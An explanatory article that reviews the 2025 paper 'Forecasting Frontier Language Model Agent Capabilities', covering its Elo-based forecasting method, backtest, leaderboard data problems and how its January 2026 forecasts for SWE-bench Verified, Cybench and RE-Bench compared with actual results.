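# "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" (2025): its methods, its predictions and their accuracy

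## How agent capabilities were forecast before 2025

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted how well AI agents would score on three benchmarks up to early 2027. Their best-known prediction is that by January 2026, agents with a simple set-up would fix 54% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and the best agents would fix 87%.

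Govind Pimpale worked on the paper at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Jérémy Scheurer and Marius Hobbhahn were at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Axel Højmark belonged to both. The project came out of the summer 2024 round of MATS, according to Apollo Research's summary, published under the same title on 24 February 2025. Scheurer had the original idea, Pimpale and Højmark ran the experiments, and Scheurer and Hobbhahn supervised.

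### Agents, scaffolds and elicitation

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. To fix a bug, it needs software that lets it open files, run programs and see the results. This software is called a scaffold, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a model plus a scaffold.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built a typical scaffold for *Cybench*. At each step, the model receives the task and its last three responses with their results. It writes out some reasoning and one command. The scaffold runs the command on a Linux machine and adds the output to the agent's memory. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or runs out of steps.

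Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a given model by improving its scaffold, tools and prompts. The gains can be very large. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-problem version of the software benchmark, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR, as OpenAI noted in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The same scaffold doesn't suit every model. When Zhang and colleagues gave their agents web search or a fuller terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better but GPT-4o did worse. A forecast of agent scores therefore means little unless the forecaster states how much elicitation it assumes.

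### The three benchmarks

Pimpale and colleagues wanted benchmarks that test economically valuable skills requiring repeated interaction with a computer, and whose problems are hard to solve but easy to check. They also wanted benchmarks that other groups used, so they could compare results.

SWE-bench Verified is derived from *SWE-bench*, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the public history of 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. For each problem, the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code, which averages some 3,000 files, and must write the change. It is not shown the tests. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved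 1.96% of the problems, though it worked without an agent's loop and a search program picked the files to show it.

Some of the failures were due to flaws in the benchmark. In one problem, the hidden test required a warning message with exact wording that wasn't in the issue. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewing each one, and discarded 68.3% of them. From the remainder it chose the 500 that make up SWE-bench Verified. The developers estimated that fewer than a tenth of these would take an engineer more than an hour.

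One of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user reports that a function called kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it uses a variable that has no value yet. The agent must find the cause and fix it. A hidden test then calls kernS on the same input and checks the result, while other tests check that the fix has broken nothing else. This problem is among the cleanest in the set. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the 500, as reported in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

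Cybench tests hacking with 40 tasks that Zhang and colleagues took from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve a secret string, the flag. Each task's difficulty can be measured by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024, agents working without hints solved no task that had taken the first team longer than 11 minutes.

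In the MOTP task, the target is a website that asks for a username, a password and one-time codes. The agent gets a copy of the site's source code, with a dummy flag in place of the real one. One file shows that the username and password are both "admin". Another compares the codes using loose equality, so the value "true" passes as a correct code. An agent that spots both mistakes can log in to the live site and read the flag. It scores 1 if it gets the flag and 0 otherwise.

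RE-Bench, from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tests agents on AI research. It has only seven tasks, each designed for eight hours of work. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains that the agent has to make code faster in two tasks, reduce a model's error (its "loss") in three, and raise a win rate in two. One of the seven tasks, listed on the *RE-Bench* page of the code index Ecosyste.ms, is to fine-tune GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into a useful chatbot by reinforcement learning.

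These tasks have no pass mark. The agent starts with working but weak code, which scores 0. A score of 1 means that it has matched a reference solution, and scores can go higher. Pimpale and colleagues call 1 the expert baseline, but the reference is one engineer's good solution, which most experts did not match in the time allowed. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) counts 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. Binksmith and colleagues put the median human score after eight hours at 0.66 and the 90th percentile at 1.22. An agent could therefore beat the typical expert with a score well below 1.

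### Two measures of general capability

Few models have scores on all three benchmarks. A forecaster can work around this by using a single measure of a model's general capability, if it predicts the benchmark scores. Pimpale and colleagues considered two such measures.

The Elo rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types any question and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer, or for a tie, and only then learns which models they were. By the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site had collected over 3 million votes. Elo is the system that chess players use: a win raises a rating and a loss lowers it, by more when the result is a surprise. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that the site later switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the ratings together to the whole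 record of votes and gives better estimates. The name Elo stuck. On the usual chess scale, the chance that people prefer model A to model B depends only on the gap between their ratings, R:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In the data that Pimpale and colleagues used, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) had a rating of 1285 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1106. A gap of 179 points means that voters should prefer GPT-4o about 74% of the time. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change these predicted preferences, so a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool. The votes record which answers people like in conversation, and it takes separate evidence to tell whether the ratings also predict skill at tasks such as fixing bugs.

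PC-1 is calculated from benchmark scores rather than votes. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so much of the information in a table of their scores is repeated. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most, and a model's value on that sum is its PC-1. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this technique to 77 models and eight benchmarks, covering areas such as knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. PC-1 accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three components together accounted for about 97%.

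Unlike Elo, PC-1 requires running every model on the same benchmarks in the same way and stops rising once models approach full marks on them.

### From compute to skills

Attempts to forecast benchmark scores grew out of scaling laws, which relate the computation spent on training a model to its error in predicting text. In 2020 Lukas Finnveden extrapolated from GPT-3's results to the scores that larger models might get on language tests. David Owen took up the same problem with many more models in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, write the general form of this approach as

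score = γ + (1 − γ) · σ(α + β · log C)

Here C is training compute, which can be estimated as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). For Llama 2 7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, that gives 8.4 × 10²² operations. The S-shaped function σ keeps the score from passing 100%, γ is the score from random guessing, and α and β come from fitting the curve to known results. Owen fitted a single α and β to models from all developers. According to Pimpale and colleagues, he could predict average performance across BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, but not performance on individual tasks.

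A single curve cannot account for the very different results that developers get from the same compute. By the formula above, Qwen1.5 14B used less than a third of the training compute of Llama 2 70B. Yet in the leaderboard data in Pimpale and colleagues' appendix, the chat version of Qwen1.5 14B scored 36% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while the chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 24%.

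Ruan and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the prediction into two steps. The first predicts capability from compute, using a separate line for each family (models of different sizes trained by the same recipe), because capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute within a family. The second predicts benchmark scores from capability, using a single S-curve for all families. This second step needs no compute figures, so it works even for models like GPT-4, whose developer has not published them.

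They also tested the method on agents. They set aside the top tenth of models on two agent benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, fitted the curve to the weaker ones, and predicted the scores of the models they had set aside. The predictions were accurate and relied heavily on the models' programming skill. This result is the closest to what Pimpale and colleagues set out to do, but it rests on only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other. The method also needs a model's own test scores to calculate its PC-1, so developers can use it to predict how a finished model will do as an agent, but not what agents will do in two years.

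Polo and colleagues developed Sloth to predict the performance of models that had not yet been trained. It replaces benchmark scores with a few underlying skills. The version they interpret most closely has three, which they label reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Each skill depends on a model's size and amount of training data, with slopes shared by all model families and a constant specific to each family. The constant represents how efficiently the family's developer turns compute into skill, and it absorbs everything the other terms omit, such as data quality. One small model is enough to estimate it. In their main test, Polo and colleagues gave Sloth data on only the smallest model of a family and used it to predict the larger models' scores on 12 benchmarks. It was often more accurate than earlier methods, including an adaptation of Owen's. For AgentBench, however, they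 had to drop the family constants to avoid overfitting, which again meant using the same law for all developers.

### What was missing

All three methods describe the typical model, but Pimpale and colleagues wanted to forecast the frontier, meaning the best performance that any model has reached by a given date or with a given amount of compute. They chose the frontier because the best model determines what people can automate at a given time and is the most likely to bring new risks. The best model can also score far above the average. Four models from September 2024 in their data scored 0%, 0%, 12% and 18% on SWE-bench Verified with the same scaffold, so the average was about 8%, less than half the top score. In 2022, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues had tried to forecast the best scores on MATH and MMLU, two question-and-answer benchmarks, but few others had forecast frontier performance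 since.

The other obstacle was a lack of data. Owen's method needs figures for training compute, and Sloth needs parameter counts, training set sizes, and results from a model in the same family. By 2025, the developers of the strongest models had largely stopped publishing such figures. Release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings were still public for almost every frontier model. Højmark suggested predicting a model's rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" includes this approach among the six methods it compares.

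## The six methods and their test on past data

Each of the six methods starts from either a model's release date or the compute used to train it. Two methods predict a benchmark score directly from that input. The other four first estimate a capability measure, either Elo or PC-1, and then use it to predict the score.

### The equations

For the direct, or one-step, methods, Pimpale and colleagues fit the curve

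y = σ(ax + b)

where x is the release date or the logarithm of compute, y is the benchmark score, and a and b come from fitting the curve to known results. A two-step method needs two equations:

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

The straight line predicts the capability measure z from the input, and the S-curve predicts the score from z. Substituting the line into the S-curve gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which has the same form as the one-step curve. A one-step forecast can therefore take any shape that a two-step forecast can. The two methods differ in which data determine the slope.

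Pimpale and colleagues fit the line to frontier models only. A model with input x_i and result y_i is on the frontier if no other model has both x_j < x_i and y_j > y_i. When the input is a date, a model is on the frontier if no earlier model did better. In their leaderboard data, Llama 3.1 70B is not on the frontier for MMLU-Pro because it scored 53% in July 2024, about six weeks after Qwen2 72B scored 54%. Only nine of the 38 models in their test are on that frontier.

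Fitting the line to every model would pull it well below the best performance of the day, because developers keep releasing small, cheap models alongside their best ones. In September 2024, for example, Qwen2.5 72B came out with an Elo of 1259 and Llama 3.2 1B with 1054, which is slightly below the score of Llama 2 13B from July 2023.

The S-curve doesn't have this problem because it relates capability to scores without using dates. Pimpale and colleagues expected weak and strong models to lie on the same curve, so they fitted it to all the models, which gave them more data.

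The compute figures need an adjustment first. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how best to divide a given amount of compute between a model's size and its training data. Developers often depart from this optimum on purpose: they train a smaller model on far more data, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. They get less capability for their compute than they could have, which makes raw figures hard to compare. Hoffmann's formula for a model's error is

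L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Following Owen, Pimpale and colleagues calculate a model's error from this formula, find the smallest amount of compute that could have reached the same error, and use that figure instead.

Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 70B show the effect. Training them took similar amounts of raw compute, 7.2 × 10²³ and 8.4 × 10²³ operations, but Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion. With Hoffmann's original constants, the adjustment halves the compute figure for Llama 3.1 8B but reduces Llama 2 70B's by only about a tenth.

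### The backtest

Pimpale and colleagues compared the methods using the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face tested open-weight models, which anyone can download. They found 51 models that also had Chatbot Arena ratings and kept the 38 with complete data. The leaderboard had six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA (science questions), MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems), BBH and MuSR (reasoning), and IFEval (following precise instructions).

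"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. Each method was first fitted to the oldest group and used to predict the scores of the second. It was then fitted to the first two groups to predict the third, and finally to the first three to predict the fourth. Each prediction therefore used only data from earlier models, as a real forecast would.

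The researchers first tested the S-curve alone, predicting the scores of all the models in a test group from their actual PC-1, Elo, compute or release date. They left the target benchmark out of PC-1 so that a score couldn't help to predict itself.

| Predictor of benchmark scores | RMSE, all models |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Elo | 0.080 |
| Compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

Next they tested the complete methods, from input to score. This time only the errors on frontier models counted.

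| Route to the benchmark score | RMSE from compute | RMSE from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| By way of Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| By way of PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Date with PC-1 did best and date with Elo came second. Compute with Elo did worst by a wide margin. This is odd because Elo predicted scores well in the first test, and all four straight lines fitted the full data closely (R² above 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit). Pimpale and colleagues don't explain the result, but they warn that the frontier errors are noisy. On MMLU-Pro, with date as the input, only four frontier models fall in the three test groups, so the gap of 1.3 percentage points between PC-1 and Elo is weak evidence that PC-1 predicts better.

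It's also hard to say whether an error of 8 or 9 points is good, because the backtest doesn't compare the six methods with a simple baseline, such as a constant forecast. All 38 models scored between 23% and 38% on GPQA, so a forecast of 30% for every model would have been off by at most 8 points.

### Why date and Elo

The three methods that use compute were not an option because compute figures for frontier models were not available. Methods that use PC-1 need benchmark scores that some frontier models lacked. Of the two remaining methods, release date with Elo had a smaller error than release date alone.

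Pimpale and colleagues call this approach "validated" in the abstract, but in the introduction they say only that it "performs competitively", which is closer to what the backtest supports. They then forecast how the strongest models would do as agents, though the backtest contained no agent tasks or proprietary models. The highest Elo among its 38 models was 1259, compared with 1335 for OpenAI's o1, the top model in their agent data.

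The tests also covered shorter periods than the forecasts, which look about two years ahead. All 38 models came out within 18 months of each other, and some test windows lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence of how accurate their predictions would be over longer periods.

### Wrong maths scores in the data

Some of the scores in the backtest were wrong. Qwen2.5 72B is listed at 1% on MATH Level 5, compared with 31% for Llama 3.1 70B and 38% for its predecessor, Qwen2 72B. In October 2024, a leaderboard user asked about the low score in the thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*. The leaderboard's staff replied that the model had not put its answers in the required format. Each prompt included five worked examples that ended with a set phrase, and the software marked a correct answer wrong if the model did not end with the same phrase.

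The 31% for Llama 3.1 70B is probably too low as well. A month earlier, in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the staff had told SandInTheDunes that the chat versions of Llama 3.1 had the same problem. They kept the penalty at the time because users need models that can copy a format from examples.

Hugging Face later regraded all 3,751 models with a better answer checker, according to its *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (14 February 2025). Scores rose by 4.66 points on average. They more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which tend to put their answers in a box that the old checker couldn't read. Pimpale and colleagues' paper, published later that month, used the old scores.

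It is hard to estimate how much the false scores affected the backtest. A model with a false score near zero drops off the frontier, so its error doesn't count in the test of complete methods. As a result, the MATH frontier in the data ends in June 2024 with Qwen2 72B. But the false scores distorted the S-curve for MATH, and they also went into PC-1 whenever it predicted one of the other five benchmarks. Elo ratings come from votes and don't depend on the answer checker, so correcting the scores might increase PC-1's lead.

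### Elo as a measure of agent ability

There is good evidence that one number can capture much of what benchmarks measure. In *benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. The group has since built a general capability index, which it converts into benchmark scores with S-curves, much as Pimpale and colleagues do with Elo.

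Elo correlates fairly well with other measures. In the backtest data, the R² between Elo and PC-1 is 0.74. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.86 between Elo and average task scores across 13 models, although a few tasks accounted for most of it.

For agents the picture is worse. Pimpale and colleagues ran a set of models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with the same simple scaffold, and METR supplied scores for RE-Bench. Three of the models had nearly the same Elo:

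| Model | Elo | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1285 | 20.6% | 12.5% | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1284 | 33.1% | 20.0% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1274 | 7.8% | 5.0% | 0.19 |

The ratings imply that voters would prefer GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini only 52% of the time. Yet GPT-4o fixed more than twice as many bugs as GPT-4o mini, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed more than four times as many. The three models rank in the same order on all three benchmarks, so the differences are unlikely to be chance. An S-curve based on Elo must give the three models almost the same score, so on SWE-bench Verified it will miss either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o mini by at least about 12 points.

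This is partly because voters reward style. LMSYS, the team behind Chatbot Arena, measured this in *Does style matter?* (2024) by adjusting the ratings for the length of each answer and its use of headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th, and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. In Pimpale and colleagues' data, GPT-4o mini is six points above that version of Claude, which suggests that they used unadjusted ratings. LMSYS noted that the adjustment is imperfect because a longer answer can also be a better one.

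Switching to PC-1 might not have solved the problem. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to a newer set of benchmarks. The first component, general capability, explained about half of the variation. Agent tasks had high weights on the second component, while some vision and mathematics tests had negative weights. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on it, and GPT-4o mini and two versions of GPT-4o were in the bottom five. The second component is only borderline significant, but it fits the pattern in the table above. If agent ability is partly separate from general capability, any single measure will miss some of it.

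The research proposal *Towards Tractable and High-Resolution Agent Capability Forecasting* objects that Elo is based mostly on single questions, while agents work over many steps. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* supports this, reporting that only about 18% of prompts in mid-2025 came from conversations with more than one turn and that 26% involved code. The proposal also warns that developers may train later models more heavily on code than on other skills. A later model would then be a better agent than an earlier one with the same Elo, whereas the S-curve assumes a fixed relationship between Elo and agent performance.

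### Inflated ratings and a changing scale

Two months after the forecasts came out, Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could raise their ratings without building better models. The site let them test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Because every rating contains some luck, the highest of many ratings will tend to be too high. In a simulation, testing 20 versions added about 50 points. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model on the real site, they were rated 1052 and 1069.

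LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the size of the effect. The simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and the error ranges of the two identical copies overlapped. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to vanish as new votes came in. The team's earlier replies on social media disappointed Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, because they didn't address the selective publishing of scores. In September 2025 the site began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrived, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

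The effect on the forecasts would be modest on either estimate. In the backtest data, the top rating rose from 1093 in July 2023 to 1259 in September 2024, or about 12 points a month. A gain of 11 points equals about one month of progress, and 50 points about four. Singh and colleagues found that private testing was concentrated among a few large companies. If every model had gained equally, the gaps between ratings would have stayed the same, and so would the forecasts.

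Elo never saturates as PC-1 does, but it has a more basic limitation, since a rating has meaning only within its pool of models. Pimpale and colleagues caution that a forecast for a given Elo describes a model with that rating relative to the models of early 2025.

The site fixes its scale by setting the rating of one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114. The gaps between other models can still change when the voters, their questions or the rules change. In 2025, for example, a new interface let people continue a conversation with a new pair of models after voting. LMArena found that counting these later votes lowered the rating of every Gemini model and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In June 2026 Arena launched a separate leaderboard for agents, which takes into account how they behave in real tasks, including how often users disapprove of their actions and how well the agents respond to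 correction.

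## The forecasts published in February 2025

Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on the scores of 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and of eight models on RE-Bench.

### The agent test runs

The simple scaffold gave each of the 17 models a command line, a Python shell and a file editor that could view, create and change files and undo mistakes. A run could last at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens. If the conversation became too long for the model to take in at once, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages but kept the instructions.

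Only 14 of the 17 models had a Chatbot Arena Elo rating, so the other three could not be used to fit a curve from Elo to benchmark scores. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rating but no Cybench score, so the Cybench forecast extrapolates further beyond its data than the SWE-bench Verified forecast does.

Pimpale and colleagues did not know in detail which scaffold METR had used for RE-Bench. RE-Bench scores also depend on how long the agent is allowed to work. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), published the same month, counts two 30-minute attempts as one hour of work and keeps the better score, so an eight-hour score is the best of 16 attempts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, needed 16 hours to do roughly as well as o1 did in one hour.

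### What elicitation is worth

With the simple scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. The top scaffolds often make several attempts at a problem, or have separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again.

A simple scaffold can close much of the gap. Anthropic, which develops Claude, got 49% from the same model with a simple prompt, a command line and a file editor. Its engineers had refined these tools carefully. For example, models sometimes gave the wrong file path after changing folders, so the engineers made the editor accept only full paths. They also let the model continue until it ended the run itself or ran out of context, and many successful runs took hundreds of turns. A cap of 50 messages would have cut those runs short, which probably explains part of the 16-point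 difference. The low-elicitation forecast is best read as a forecast for agents under tight limits, since even a simple scaffold can do much better without them.

Pimpale and colleagues fitted the low-elicitation curve only to results from their own scaffold, and added results from public leaderboards for the high-elicitation curve. Elicitation affects only the second step of the method, which predicts benchmark scores from Elo ratings, because a model's Chatbot Arena rating doesn't depend on an agent scaffold.

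The high-elicitation forecast has the advantage of describing the best agents made public. But almost every data point uses a different scaffold, so the curve mixes progress in models with progress in scaffolds. If scaffolds improved more slowly after 2024 than before, the forecast would be too high even if models improved at the expected rate.

Both curves also need a ceiling. Pimpale and colleagues set it at 1, or 100%, for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. For RE-Bench, where scores can exceed 1, they set it at 1.67, which changes the equation to

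y = 1.67 · σ(ez + f)

where z is the Elo rating and y the score. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the highest possible scores on the seven tasks range from 1.25 to 2.53 and average 1.82, so the assumed ceiling is slightly low.

The ceiling for SWE-bench Verified is more of a problem because some of its tasks are faulty. Epoch AI estimates that the share is probably 5% to 10%, and all the models it has tested have together solved only 87% of the tasks. If agents could solve at most 90%, the true curve would approach 90% without reaching it, and a forecast date for that score would mean little.

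### A forecast worked by hand

A pocket calculator is enough to roughly reproduce the low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified. The illustration below uses the scores in the paper's appendix and is not the fit that Pimpale and colleagues made.

The first step is to predict the best Elo rating in January 2026. A straight line through the seven rated models on the frontier rises by about 77 points a year and reaches about 1400 on 1 January 2026. At that pace, voters would prefer each year's best model to the previous year's about 61% of the time.

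The second step turns the Elo rating into a score, using an S-curve through two points. One is the average of the seven models rated between 1256 and 1285, with a rating of about 1270 and a score of 19.2%. The other is o1, with a rating of 1335 and a score of 34.2%.

On the S-curve, equal steps in Elo multiply the odds (the number of problems solved for each one not solved) by the same factor. A score of 19.2% means odds of 0.192 / 0.808, or 0.24, and 34.2% means odds of 0.52. These scores are 65 Elo points apart, so each 65-point step multiplies the odds by about 2.19. Another 65 points brings the rating to 1400, the prediction for January 2026. The odds there are 0.52 × 2.19 = 1.14, which is a score of 1.14 / 2.14, or 53%, compared with the published forecast of 54%.

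Continuing along the same line and curve gives the later scores:

| Elo | Odds | Score | Where the rating comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1270 | 0.24 | 19% | average of seven models |
| 1335 | 0.52 | 34% | o1 |
| 1400 | 1.14 | 53% | line, January 2026 |
| 1465 | 2.49 | 71% | line, November 2026 |
| 1530 | 5.44 | 84% | line, September 2027 |
| 1572 | 9.00 | 90% | line, March 2028 |

Pimpale and colleagues expected low-elicitation agents to reach 90% in January 2028, two months earlier than in this version. A least-squares fit to all 14 rated models removes the difference, giving 54% for January 2026 and reaching 90% in January 2028.

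The close match shows that the published figures follow from the data, but it doesn't make them reliable. The two-point curve leaves out o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model with a rating of 1306. The curve predicts a score of 27% for that model, which scored 18.2%. The result also depends heavily on o1. If o1 had scored 30% instead of 34.2%, the two-point forecast for January 2026 would fall from 53% to 44%, and the forecast date for reaching 90% would slip to mid-2029. Using all 14 models reduces this dependence, but o1 still has a large influence because its rating is the closest to the ratings being forecast.

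Eliciting more from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a better scaffold raised its score from 33% to 62%. That gain corresponds to roughly 100 Elo points on the curve, or about 16 months of progress in models at 77 points a year.

### The published forecasts

These are the forecasts for January 2026:

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
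| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none |

Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54% and 87% for SWE-bench Verified in both the abstract and the results section, but give 55% and 85% in the introduction. The first pair is better to judge the forecasts by because it appears in both of those sections.

The low- and high-elicitation forecasts for Cybench differ by only 11 percentage points, or about four of its 40 tasks. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because people had put much less work into scaffolds for Cybench than for SWE-bench Verified. If so, more work on scaffolds could raise scores above the high-elicitation forecast without a better model.

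RE-Bench has no high-elicitation forecast because there were no public results to base one on. METR had not put much work into elicitation, so Pimpale and colleagues warn that their forecast score of 0.73 may be too low. That score would still be higher than the typical human expert's.

Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when agents would reach a fixed score on each benchmark. They chose 90% on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench as an arbitrary mark of strong performance, and 1 on RE-Bench because that is the reference solution's score. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

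| Score to reach | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | January 2028 | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| 90% on Cybench | June 2027 | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| 1 on RE-Bench | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) | none |

Higher elicitation brings forward the date when agents are forecast to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified by almost two years. The low-elicitation forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are almost the same for January 2026, but agents are forecast to reach 90% on Cybench seven months sooner because its curve is steeper. The Cybench curve excludes o1.

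The forecasts cover only software engineering, hacking and machine learning engineering. Pimpale and colleagues say they left out the notable benchmarks GAIA and OSWorld, which test browsing and the use of other tools.

### Where the intervals come from

Pimpale and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, a standard way to estimate uncertainty from a small data set. They drew a new data set of the same size at random from the original points, allowing the same point to be picked more than once. They then fitted the curves again and recorded the date on which the new curves reach the chosen score. They repeated this 10,000 times. A 95% interval leaves out the earliest 2.5% and the latest 2.5% of these dates.

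The method shows how much a forecast depends on which models are in the data. If 14 models are drawn at random from a set of 14, with repeats allowed, for example, about 35% of draws would leave out o1, and the S-curve would then have to rely on weaker models. Pimpale and colleagues point out that the median of the 10,000 dates may differ from the forecast based on the full data.

The RE-Bench forecast, based on only eight models, has by far the widest interval, from August 2025 to May 2033. Pimpale and colleagues describe this as more than eight years, but it is seven years and nine months. The interval is so wide that the central date of December 2026 is not very informative.

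All the intervals extend much further after the central date than before it. For SWE-bench Verified with high elicitation, the interval starts five months before the central date and ends 18 months after it. This asymmetry is expected when the speed of progress is uncertain. In the example worked by hand, the best model needs another 172 Elo points after January 2026 to reach 90%, which takes 2.2 years at 77 points a year. Doubling the speed would save 1.1 years, while halving it would add 2.2 years.

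The bootstrap intervals don't account for errors shared by all 10,000 fits. Each fit relies on the assumptions that the best Elo rating rises in a straight line, that the link between Elo and agent skill is fixed, that scores follow an S-curve and that the curve's ceiling is in the right place. If ratings began to rise faster, or if faulty tasks held scores down, the true date could easily fall outside the interval. Pimpale and colleagues say that their small sample alone should imply large uncertainty.

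### The warning about reasoning models

Pimpale and colleagues worried most about a change already under way in how developers improved models. Almost all the models in their data owed their progress mainly to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. OpenAI had introduced o1, a reasoning model, which learns to spend more computation working through a problem before it answers. If developers could now improve models in this way too, a trend from the earlier period might underestimate future progress.

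The agent scores showed little evidence of this yet. o1's Elo rating was 51 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but with the simple scaffold it solved only about one percentage point more of SWE-bench Verified. The smaller o1-mini did worse than GPT-4o despite having a higher rating. In these results, reasoning models were, if anything, weaker agents than their Elo ratings suggested.

Later models could do better than the forecasts predict. Apollo Research's summary gives the example of reinforcement learning on agent tasks, in which a model practises tasks such as fixing bugs and training reinforces the behaviour that succeeds. This could make a model a much better agent without raising its Elo much, so the S-curve would underestimate its score. Agents could also improve by using far more computation on each task, which the forecasts don't take into account. Pimpale and colleagues suggest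 adding a term for this in future work.

Although the intervals leave more room for delay, the researchers were more concerned that progress would come early. They warned that reasoning models might make even the high-elicitation forecasts too low, and according to Apollo Research's summary, some of them already thought the estimates were too conservative.

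## How the forecasts compare with results through 2026

By January 2026, agents had done much better on hacking and AI research than Pimpale and colleagues forecast, and slightly worse on fixing bugs. The table compares the forecasts with the best results reported by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI collected when it reviewed a public forecasting survey.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Survey median | Best result, end of 2025 |
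|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast is the fair one to compare with these results. It was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The same method had a typical error of 9.5 points in the backtest. RE-Bench had only a low-elicitation forecast, which was far too low. The forecast score was 0.73, but the best actual score rose from 0.61 to 1.13 during 2025.

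The AI Digest's survey drew 421 responses. Most respondents expected fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Many also answered after OpenAI had announced that its reasoning model o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The strongest model in Pimpale and colleagues' data was the older o1.

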